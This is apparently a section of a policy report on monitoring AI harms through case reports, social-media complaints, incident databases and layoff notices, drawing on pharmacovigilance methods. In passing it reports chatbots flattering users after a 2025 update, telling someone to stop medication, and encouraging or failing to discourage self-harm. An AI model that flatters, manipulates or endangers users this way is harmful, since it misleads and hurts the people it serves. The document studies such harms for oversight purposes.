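Case reports can still reveal a harm that takes years to appear if the harm is unusual enough. The James Lind Library describes a young woman with a rare vaginal tumour, whose mother suggested that the cause might be diethylstilboestrol, a drug the mother had taken during pregnancy two decades earlier. She was right to suspect it. But a report twenty years after exposure does little to help people who have already taken the drug.

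### How long it took to withdraw a drug

These are well-known cases, so they may not be typical. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every medicine withdrawn over side effects since 1950. Case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of those they found. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for the 1990s and 35% for 2000 to 2008, though the last figure covers only 26 drugs.

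Case reports were usually the evidence for withdrawing a drug, but they rarely led to quick action. The median time from the first published report to the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Newer drugs get their first report sooner after launch, but the time from that report to withdrawal has not become consistently shorter. A network that only sped up reporting would shorten the part of the process that is already improving.

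Reports of deaths did not always lead to a quick withdrawal. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, studied 95 drugs withdrawn because people had died. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% came off the market within a year of the first reported death, and 47% took more than two years.

Both reviews start from drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so neither can show how many reports were false alarms. The 2015 review cites a study that followed reports forward from publication. Five medical journals published case reports of 63 suspected reactions in 1997, and 52 of these never received a detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported the suspicion in only three cases. The other 60 weren't necessarily wrong, since few were checked. But this is a problem for using reports to decide what to measure, because in medicine the measuring often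 didn't happen.

### Which AI harms fit the rule

Reports can catch harms such as faked images of pupils early, because these are hard to mistake for anything else and classmates see them almost at once. An allergy missing from a patient's notes is harder to trace to its cause, as heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib were. Doctors and nurses left allergies out of notes before any software wrote them, so a pharmacist who finds one omission has little reason to blame the software. The hospital would learn more by comparing the rate of omissions before and after it installed the product. It is similarly hard to tell from single reports whether AI has reduced junior hiring.

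The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 was easy to notice because the change was sudden and users could compare the product with the one they had used a week earlier. Dai and colleagues report that some users posted evidence that it had become worse at quantitative tasks, while others invented absurd or alarming prompts to test how far the praise would go. If the model had gradually become more flattering over a year, users would have had much less to compare, and there might have been no wave of complaints.

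More ordinary failures are also often reported by people rather than by automatic monitoring. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Sidhu and colleagues cite this figure. In the company's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

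These figures need care when applied to social harms. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers and customers. Most of the serious incidents that the researchers examined closely involved slow performance or failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid outputs. Almost half of the services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, so people's share may fall as monitoring improves.

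Users were often the ones who identified invalid outputs. In one example, a monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. It would not detect a summary that leaves out an allergy, because the software returns the summary on time and in the right format. However, generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to human reports, which often went to the wrong team first.

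### Chatbots and mental-health crises

Users' distress is harder to date than the flattery, because no single release marks its start. One early sign was a change in how people used ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues describe a separate analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, in which reports of using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Somebody watching the forum could have seen this almost as it happened, but could not have learned from the posts how common such use was or whether it hurt anyone.

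The complaints about medication in April 2025 were more direct evidence of danger. A single transcript can show that a chatbot told someone to stop taking medication, and a report is a good way to bring that to light. But these reports don't show whether chatbots make their users ill more often than they would otherwise be. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that some of any very large group of users will have them, and people in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. As with rofecoxib, answering the question would take health records or controlled studies that compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

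### What social media adds

Nobody has to fill in a form to complain on Reddit. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried to turn such complaints into a monitoring system. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. Collect 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026.
2. Have a language model pick out those that describe harm from AI, which left 575,000.
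3. Have the model summarise each post and group the recurring themes into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.
4. Assign every post to the categories and plot how the numbers change over time.

The clearest result concerns grief over chatbots that a company had changed or withdrawn. About 8,500 posts mourned one, and the number of posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first removed GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Rowe and colleagues say that the effect was visible within days, far sooner than incident databases could have shown it, but they did not measure when those databases picked it up, so the lead time is unknown. OpenAI chose both dates itself, so the posts gave it no warning of the removals, but they did show how badly some people took them.

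The method did better at finding harms that experts had not listed. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue built largely from published research. The catalogue had no entry for grief over a lost chatbot, or for the extra work that falls on staff when managers adopt AI too early. This supports the claim that open-ended reports reveal harms a survey designer would not think to ask about. But Reddit users rarely discussed some harms that experts had listed, such as the concentration of power, and over 70% of the posts described harm to the writer.

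Some posts describe events that an employer would probably never report. One writer watched a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database query, and the company then rewrote its rules. A standing network that relied on official contacts could easily miss the incident because the company dealt with it privately.

The data are also noisy. In a test sample, about 30% of the posts that the model labelled as harmful were not about harm from AI. In the full set, 45% of the posts included ordinary frustration with a product. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public. Nobody knows how many people used a given chatbot without complaining.

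Hindsight may also make the results look stronger than they are. Rowe and colleagues chose their 1,000 forums by the share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period, which would favour forums where complaints had been growing. They also built the categories from all eighteen months of posts. An analyst in August 2025 would have had no category for grief over a chatbot and would have had to spot it as a new theme among thousands of other complaints.

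Many of the posts express fears, for instance that a chatbot will leak private conversations, rather than report events. Rowe and colleagues leave to later research whether such fears tend to come before real harm. If they do, social media could give an earlier warning than any case report, which can be written only after somebody has been hurt.

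## Who reports, who stays silent, and what gets blamed on AI

Reddit users are not typical of the public, and neither are the people who report to older systems. Their reports can still give a warning if the bias is steady, and Alberto Musalem's argument for listening to contacts depends on that. But the bias can shift when an office changes whom it asks, when people who used to keep quiet start to report, or when blaming a particular cause becomes fashionable.

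### Who gets asked, and who makes the news

The Federal Reserve curates its Beige Book contacts, and readers can work out some of the resulting mix. Each District gets roughly equal space whatever the size of its economy, about four pages in the edition that closed in late August 2026. Within a District, a Bank may deliberately weight its contacts, as Richmond does towards rural areas.

Coverage is much less even across sectors. The Beige Book gives little space to hotels, restaurants, health care, education and government, according to Assanie and colleagues, so it missed much of the boom in leisure spending after Covid restrictions ended. Hospitals and colleges do appear, however. Boston's contacts reported flat employment at hospitals in the summer of 2026, and some university and non-profit leaders sit on the Banks' advisory councils.

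The mix of firm sizes is the hardest to see because the Beige Book doesn't break it down. It may also matter most for AI, since large firms are the most likely to use it. If a Bank replaced ten shopkeepers on its list with ten executives of national chains, its chapter would probably describe much more AI use, even if no firm had changed anything.

AI incident databases have a different filter, which is whether a journalist wrote the story. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that databases built from news contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that are slow, diffuse or built into a system. The contents of the AI Incident Database (AIID) fit that description. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 attached reports that the database held on 10 March 2025. Typical entries included Tesla crashes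 and deepfake scams. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58.

A few people also decide much of what goes into the database. Most submitters send one report, but a handful have sent hundreds, and the most active are or were editors of the database. Since 2023 the editors have tagged official replies from developers and deployers, and only 5.8% of new incidents have one. Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and they use the database to study how companies and lawmakers respond to failures. These are strong reasons to expect a bias towards sudden events, but nobody can measure its size, because there is no complete list of AI harms to compare the database with.

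Surveys need the same scrutiny. About 16% of businesses answered the Census Bureau's special AI questions in the winter of 2023–24, according to Bonney and colleagues, and the survey's estimate of AI use in February 2024 was 5.4%. If none of the businesses that didn't answer used AI, the true share among all those asked would be 0.16 × 5.4%, or about 0.9%. If all of them did, it would be about 85%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the published figure depends on assuming that firms that didn't answer resemble those that did.

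The Bureau does have one great advantage because it drew the sample itself. It knows the industry, size and location of the firms that didn't reply and can weight the answers accordingly, although it can't correct for firms that answered because they were keen on AI. A standing network could copy this part of a survey with little effort by listing everybody it asked and recording who didn't reply.

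### How much goes unreported

To measure underreporting, researchers need a second count of the same events. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, covers 37 studies from 12 countries that had one. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects in hospitals or general practices, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share left unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

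A newer study of American vaccine reports found higher but very uneven reporting. Elaine Miller, Michael McNeil and colleagues (2020) compared reports to VAERS with the rates that researchers had found in health records. Depending on the vaccine, VAERS received reports of between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and between 12% and 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Anaphylaxis could therefore be nearly six times as likely to be reported after one vaccine as after another.

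Clinicians' reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions are mostly ordinary. Elena Lopez-Gonzalez, Maria Herdeiro and Adolfo Figueiras reviewed 45 studies of these reasons in 2009. In 95% of the studies, some clinicians believed that only severe reactions needed reporting. Procrastination or lack of time came up in 77%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion in 72%. In two-thirds, some clinicians thought one case could not add to medical knowledge, and in the same share, some thought it was nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible.

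Most of these reasons for not reporting would apply to a pharmacist who finds an allergy missing from an AI-written summary. The pharmacist has already fixed the problem, can't prove that the software caused it, and has other patients waiting. Legal protection for reporters would not remove any of these obstacles.

Reports on medical devices offer a partial test, because the FDA has long collected them and some devices now contain AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. *More than Algorithms* (David Lyell, Ying Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reported events involving devices that use machine learning, from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, and 16% involved harm. The reports may over-represent visible faults, because a blurred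 scan is easier to notice than a wrong conclusion from a clear one, which may look like any other result.

Even a filed report may not reveal whether AI was involved. Jessica Handley, Seth Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI, and that 148, more than a third, had too little information to tell. The review could not estimate how many faults went unreported, because nobody had independently searched hospitals for them. Software that summarises patients' notes may not count as a medical device at all, so its errors may not belong in a reporting system for devices.

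Mengesha and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind for chatbots. They estimated how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support over it. Their estimates were 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while AIID held two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimates start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and assume that other companies' chatbots are similar. They could be far off, and most of these conversations probably led to no injury that a journalist could report, but no reasonable correction would reduce the estimates from millions to dozens.

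### The box that nobody ticked

American employers must file a notice before a mass layoff under WARN laws, and in March 2025 New York's labour department added a checkbox to its form. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), employers use the checkbox to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who tick it must name the technology.

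By early 2026 New York had received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* found that none of them had reported doing so. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the employers that filed, and that all three have discussed adopting AI tools. The National Law Review's count was still zero in May 2026.

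A national count makes it less likely that AI had caused no mass layoffs in New York, though that is still possible. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the reasons employers give when they announce cuts. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers blamed AI for 4.5% of the job cuts they announced, according to a calculation by the consultancy Oxford Economics in Fortune (2026). At that rate, about seven of the 162 New York employers would have ticked the box. Zero is low next to that, but the comparison is loose because the national figure counts jobs rather than employers, and a few very large announcements weigh heavily in it.

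The National Law Review suggests several innocent reasons for leaving the box blank. The state changed the form without changing the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. Nobody has defined "technological innovation or automation". Employers may also think AI has to be the only cause, although the form asks whether it contributed at all. Two months before the box existed, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified simple reluctance to tick it as an obstacle to the policy.

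In one of its August surveys, the New York Fed asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey about AI. Very few reported layoffs caused by AI, but some had cut back hiring because of it, and others were hiring people who knew how to use it. AI-driven mass layoffs were therefore probably rare, as the blank boxes suggest, but the form could not capture the more common effect, reduced hiring, because a firm that leaves junior posts empty never has to file a notice.

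### After the news coverage

Publicity can distort reporting as easily as reluctance can, by producing more reports. A well-measured case is Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet. In 2007 its manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of the tablets sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie write in *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (2009) that New Zealand's monitoring centre received 14 reports of side effects in the thirty years before the change and more than 1,400 in the eighteen months after it. The monthly rate rose about 2,000-fold.

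Faasse and colleagues later found that reports rose after television news covered the story, and that the rise was in the symptoms the programmes had mentioned. A regulator who saw only the monthly count would have had good reason to suspect that the tablet was dangerous.

With RotaShield, by contrast, publicity mostly brought in real cases of bowel obstruction, a specific condition that a doctor can see on a scan. Tiredness and headaches are common whether or not people take medicine, so publicity does most damage to reports of vague, everyday problems like these. Publicity also doesn't increase reports as consistently as these cases suggest. Keith Hoffman, Andrea Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied American drugs that were the subject of FDA safety alerts and found no general surge in reports afterwards.

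Reports of faked images of pupils are easier to check, like those of bowel obstruction, because somebody can produce the image. Complaints that a chatbot has made a user anxious, or that AI has made a workplace worse, are harder to check, like those of tiredness, and a widely shared news story could quickly multiply them.

### Blaming AI for job cuts

Most of the evidence on misplaced blame concerns layoffs. American employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts through November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). AI's share of all announced cuts rose from under 5% to 21%.

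Part of that rise came from a fall in cuts announced for other reasons. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), and government cuts fell by 92%. If employers had announced as many cuts for other reasons as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 11%. But the number of cuts blamed on AI also rose 2.6-fold, which the fall in other cuts does not explain.

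Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that Challenger's count records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure the cause. Critics think many employers give AI as a false reason, which they call AI washing. Oxford Economics suspects firms of trying "to dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause is something like earlier over-hiring. In 2025 employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 cuts and tariffs for fewer than 8,000. Martha Gimbel, head of the Budget Lab at Yale, calls that implausible in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, because workforces don't adjust to a new technology so quickly. The gap might also mean that firms were reluctant to blame tariffs.

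If executives cite AI to please investors, it hasn't worked well. The Irish Times (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis in which shares of companies that cited AI in job cuts did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index over the next thirty trading days. This weakens the incentive to cite AI, although when executives wrote the announcements they may not have known the shares would do worse.

The critics can also go too far, because some employers who blame AI are probably right. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis that found weakness in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, the kinds of work most exposed to generative AI. The payroll studies of young workers point the same way. The count doesn't show which employers are right.

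The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI also varies greatly from month to month. The table gives Challenger's figures for four months, as reported by Blumenfeld; Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025); CME Group; Wilkins; and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news item.

| Month | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
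| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | about 1,200 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

A few large announcements can move the total, so its thirtyfold drop between May and October doesn't mean that AI became thirty times less disruptive. In November 2026 makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio led all states with 15,790. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN links the plan to automation. Blumenfeld doesn't attribute either total to one company, but this plan probably explains much of the jump. If so, November's figure includes several years of job losses, most of which haven't happened yet. CME Group warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from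 later ones.

### Errors in opposite directions

AI probably caused some of the job cuts for which New York employers left the box blank, and probably didn't cause some of the cuts attributed to it in national announcements. These two errors need not be the same size, so the true number may not lie halfway between the two counts. The errors arise because the audiences differ. Companies make announcements to investors and journalists, who may see AI as a sign of a modern company, but they send state notices to officials, who may ask questions.

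Errors in attributing job cuts would do harm even if they cancelled out in the total. Suppose a law firm replaces 500 clerks with software and blames weak demand, while a retailer that hired too many people cuts 500 jobs and blames AI. The total blamed on AI, 500, would be correct, but a state that used it to plan retraining would spend the money on shop workers and miss the clerks. An agency that used the reports to decide what to measure would study retail, find no job losses from AI, and might wrongly conclude that the worry was unfounded.

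Trends are sturdier than totals, under conditions that a line of arithmetic makes clear:

reports = (share of real events reported × real events) + events wrongly blamed on the product

If the share of cases reported stays the same and few events are wrongly blamed on AI, reports and real events grow at the same rate. For example, a harm with 1,000 real cases and a reporting share of 6%, the median that Hazell and Shakir's figure implies, produces 60 reports. If real cases rise by 10% to 1,100, reports also rise by 10%, to 66. But when the share reported is this low, a small change in it can affect the number of reports more than a real change in the harm does. If a news story lifts the share from 6% to 9%, the same 1,100 cases produce 99 reports, a rise of 65% from the original 60.

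Mengesha and colleagues also say that stable biases cancel out between periods as long as the measurement method stays fixed. Their chatbot figures suggest that this condition fails in the incident databases. AIID's matches rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold. Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or general accounts of the problem. Counting only entries about individuals, the rise is threefold, still well above the estimate, although suicides and harmful conversations need not grow at the same rate. Later changes in what editors choose to enter would distort the count again.

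The Beige Book has done better, apart from the years after the pandemic, when job growth moved to sectors it barely covers. Assanie and colleagues found that in early 2025 it agreed with the official figures again, as growth stalled. So even if the contacts stay the same, their bias can change as the economy does. This matters for AI, which will probably reach the Fed's usual contacts and the under-represented sectors at different speeds.

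Reports about an established medicine that is getting no publicity are probably steady enough to show a trend. Comparing two products is riskier, because the share of cases reported varied widely between vaccines. Employers' explanations are the least steady, as the table shows. The Census Bureau surveys a known sample with the same question every two weeks, so its trend on AI use was usable until it changed the wording in November 2025.

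The answer on New York's checkbox has always been none so far, so its bias has been steady, but nobody can learn anything from it. Other states are trying stricter rules. Giella reports that Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026, and that from July 2027 California will require employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff and will publish totals every quarter. If California's first figures are above zero, the difference from New York's will mostly reflect the difference between the two rules. Seeing a trend will take at least a second year under the same rule.

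## Telling a real signal from coincidence

Suppose a standing network asks 500 contacts about AI. One particular harm has affected 1% of them, and half of those affected report it. Each contact then has a 0.5% chance of sending a true report, so the chance that the central office receives at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92%

Even a small network would usually receive a report of a harm that affects one contact in a hundred. But if another 0.5% of contacts wrongly blame AI for something, the chance of at least one false report is 92%. The office should expect a report whether or not AI has harmed anyone, so a single report is very weak evidence of harm.

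The office could wait for several similar reports before investigating. It would receive an average of 2.5 false reports per round if the harm weren't occurring, and about five reports, half of them true, if it were. If it investigated only after receiving five or more in a round, it would catch a real harm in about 56% of rounds and raise a false alarm in about 11% of rounds without one. An office that asked eight times a year, as often as the Beige Book comes out, would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm a year about any one harm that wasn't occurring, if each round's mistakes were unrelated. It would probably be watching for dozens of harms.

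A network of this size can show that a harm may exist, but the number of reports doesn't show how common it is. Five affected contacts who report half the time produce as many true reports as 25 who report a tenth of the time. If the share who report falls from half to 6%, the median for side effects of medicines, the chance of hearing about the harm at all falls from 92% to 26%. After a round with no reports, an office that knew half of affected contacts report could be 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than 1.2% of its contacts. If 6% report, it could rule out, with the same confidence, only a harm that affects more than about 10%.

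### Comparing reports with other reports

Medicines regulators rarely know what share of cases gets reported either, so they compare reports about one product with reports about all the others. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the European Union's database of suspected side effects holds nearly 17.9 million cases. Software produced 14,555 monitoring reports from it in 2025, covering 2,799 active substances.

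The basic calculation needs only four numbers. The figures below are invented and apply the method to AI products.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other AI products | c = 100 | d = 9,700 | 9,800 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the share of reports that concern delusions in the two rows:

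PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,800) = 9.8

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (20 ÷ 180) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,700) ≈ 10.8

*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the PRR the other way round, as the chatbot's share of delusion reports divided by its share of other reports. That gives a PRR of 9.1 here, while the ROR is the same either way.

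Analysts then apply thresholds. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment*, a study of hormone therapy, uses a common set but notes that no universal standard exists. The PRR must be at least 2, with a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. The ROR must have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Both tests also require at least three reports. The invented chatbot passes both easily, with a chi-squared value of about 133 and a confidence interval that starts at 6.5. Five delusion reports out of 200 would have been just enough to pass both.

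A PRR of 9.8 means that delusions make up 9.8 times as large a share of the complaints about this chatbot as of the complaints about other products. It does not mean that the chatbot's users are 9.8 times as likely to have delusions, because the same complaints would give the same ratio whether the chatbot had a thousand users or a hundred million.

Very small counts produce extreme ratios. If an analyst expects 0.01 reports of some combination, based on the rest of the database, and one arrives, the observed number is 100 times the expected one. Bayesian methods start by assuming that most combinations are unremarkable, and move the estimate away from 1 only as reports accumulate. One simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. This cuts the ratio of 100 to about 3, but lowers the chatbot's ratio of observed to expected reports only from 8.3 to 7.1. *Androgenetic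 alopecia drugs and male infertility*, a study of hair-loss drugs, requires a signal to pass two Bayesian tests as well as the PRR and the ROR.

Tan and colleagues prefer estimating the strength of a signal to sorting combinations into signals and non-signals. Two combinations might have an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with a plausible range from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. An office with money for one study might reasonably choose the first, because its true ratio could be much higher.

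### How the ratio moves when the harm doesn't

The number of people the chatbot has harmed is the same in every row of this table, which continues the invented example.

| Change in the reports | PRR |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 |
| News coverage prompts 20 more delusion reports about this chatbot | 17.8 |
| Users send 800 complaints about this chatbot's price | 1.96 |
| A scandal brings 1,000 delusion reports about a rival chatbot | 0.98 |

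News coverage nearly doubles the ratio. The analyst can't detect this from the four numbers and would have to read the new reports and check their dates. The complaints about price push the chatbot's ratio just below the threshold of 2, and the scandal at its rival hides the signal completely. Pharmacovigilance specialists call this last effect *masking*. The flood of reports about Covid-19 vaccines made it a practical concern during the pandemic, and a methods group of European regulators has assessed its impact.

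The ratio also depends on which reports are used for comparison. If half of the 9,800 other reports concern warehouse robots and self-driving cars, which have no obvious way to cause delusions, leaving them out halves the ratio to 4.9. An analyst who wanted an alarming figure could keep them in. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a review of 100 randomly chosen studies that used these methods on medicines. Many of the studies overstated the evidence for a causal link, based clinical advice on their results or used them to rank drugs by safety, especially in their abstracts.

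### How often screening is right

Researchers test a screening method on combinations where they already know the answer. *Sensitivity* is the share of real reactions that the method flags, and *positive predictive value* is the share of its flags that are real. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* tested the ROR on Dutch reports of reactions that take a long time to appear. Its sensitivity ranged from 60% to 87%, rising as reports accumulated, and its positive predictive value was between 93% and 100%. Another method, which looked for patterns in the timing of reactions, had a similar positive predictive value but a sensitivity of only 8% to 34%.

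Those results are encouraging for slow harms, but the test covered combinations that had already collected several reports. It could not count harms that hardly anybody reported, such as heart attacks from rofecoxib. The positive predictive value also depends on the share of tested combinations that are real harms. That share is probably lower in everyday screening, which covers far more unremarkable combinations.

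The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of ratio. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes a European research project that found regulators can choose among these ratios mainly for convenience. The threshold should depend on how early they want a warning, how many signals they can tolerate and how many staff they have.

The European Medicines Agency publishes what happens to the signals it reviews, including the ones it rejects. In 2025 its staff looked in detail at 1,201 potential signals, about two-thirds from screening the database and most of the rest from the scientific literature. They closed 894 (74%), kept 99 under observation and were still working on 175. They passed 33 (2.7%) to the committee that assesses the safety of medicines.

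National regulators sent the committee another 27 signals, bringing the total to 60. For 26 of these (43%), the committee recommended changing the product information, for example to say that the cancer drug afatinib can make eyelashes grow. It thought routine monitoring was enough for 12, and one, on a chikungunya vaccine and hospital admissions among the elderly, led to a full review. The committee had not finished assessing the other 21 by the end of the year.

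*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) covers the 603 potential signals that the FDA reported from its database between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the label. This success rate is much higher than the European one, but the difference probably reflects where each count starts. The FDA reported only about 48 signals a year, which is close to the European committee's 60 and far below the 1,201 that European staff reviewed.

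Regulatory action also doesn't prove the suspicion was right. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 of the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and these supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases. Sentinel, the agency's own system for searching insurance claims, had relevant assessments for four signals, none of which supported the action. The FDA may have had evidence it did not publish, or it may have acted before anybody had done a thorough study. Adding a sentence to a label is a small step, so acting on weak evidence can be sensible.

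Drug companies were a worse source of signals than regulators' own staff. In a European Union pilot from February 2018 to December 2025, companies monitored the database for selected substances and sent in 61 signals on their own initiative. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one. This is a reason for caution about having AI companies screen reports about their own products, though the pilot covered only selected substances.

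### From a signal to a cause

Once a combination stands out, reviewers read the individual cases. They begin by removing duplicates, since a doctor, a patient and a company may all report the same event. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency checked 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates and produced 106,666 combined reports. Without this step, two reports of one delusion would count as two delusions, and in a small network that could be enough to start an investigation.

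The next step is *causality assessment*, a judgement about whether the product caused the event in a particular patient. One widely used method is the Naranjo scale, from 1981, which has ten questions. Most of the points come from these:

- Did the event happen after the patient took the drug? (+2 for yes, −1 for no)
- Did it improve when the patient stopped? (+1 for yes)
- Did it come back when the patient started again? (+2 for yes, −1 for no)
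- Could something else have caused it? (−1 for yes, +2 for no)

The other questions cover topics such as dose, objective evidence and earlier reports. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the event, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means it is doubtful that it did.

The scale was not designed for chatbots, but an invented case shows how it might apply to them. A man develops delusions after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot (+2). They get worse when he uses it more (+1) and fade when his family takes his phone away (+1), and the transcripts are objective evidence (+1). If he has no history of mental illness and no other likely cause, he scores another 2, which makes 7, or "probable". If he was already mentally ill, he loses a point instead, which makes 4, or "possible". The result depends on his medical history, which a complaint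 on Reddit is unlikely to include.

For the allergy missing from a patient's notes, the reviewer can do better than the scale by having the original notes run through the same version of the software again to see whether it repeats the omission. This is far easier than giving a patient a suspected drug a second time. A repeat would show that the software can make the mistake, but not how often it does.

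Even a convincing set of cases can't show how often a problem occurs among people who take a drug, so regulators turn to health records and insurance claims, where they can also count the people who took it and had no problem. But *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* warns that a database may be too small or may not record the right drugs and diagnoses. Coste et al. (2022), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, reviewed ways of finding signals directly in such data and found none that worked best for every drug and outcome. They found limited evidence in favour of designs that compare each patient with themselves at another time, as one of the rofecoxib studies did.

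### What AI reports lack

The four-number table needs reports that use the same words for the same event. Medicines regulators have a standard dictionary of reactions for this, but nobody has applied any AI classification scheme to the whole AI Incident Database. Sidhu and colleagues add that the technology changes faster than the categories. In a scheme based on methods from before modern language models, most incidents would now fall under "other", but if the scheme were revised often, one year's figures could not be compared with the next year's.

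Reports also have to identify the product. This takes work even for medicines. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency recoded the medicines or active substances named in 66,150 reports. Unlike an active substance, a chatbot can change overnight under the same name. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, lasted about a week, and a database that recorded only "ChatGPT" would have mixed complaints about it with complaints about every other version. Sidhu and colleagues compare reporting forms proposed by official bodies. The European Commission's form has fields for the software version and a registration number. The OECD's form focuses more on how people were using the system and how independently it acted. A pharmacist could describe the use but probably wouldn't know the version, so the hospital or the supplier would have to add it.

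The largest gap is the shortage of other reports to compare against. The AI Incident Database holds so few incidents, spread over so many products, that most combinations of product and harm would have at most one report. Dai and colleagues conclude that analysts can do little with such collections beyond counting news events by type and severity. They knew of no public system in mainstream use that collects and combines individual reports about a particular AI product.

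Rowe and colleagues' collection of 575,000 Reddit posts is closer to the right size, and each post has a category. An analyst could try computing ratios for products named in the posts, but many posts are mislabeled, and ratios can't remove errors that affect one product more than another.

When the background rate is unknown, a list of users can sometimes be used instead. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users. Suppose a group files 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict, and no group reports harm more than 1.25 times as readily as the average. The group's true risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The test also limits false alarms over repeated rounds of checking.

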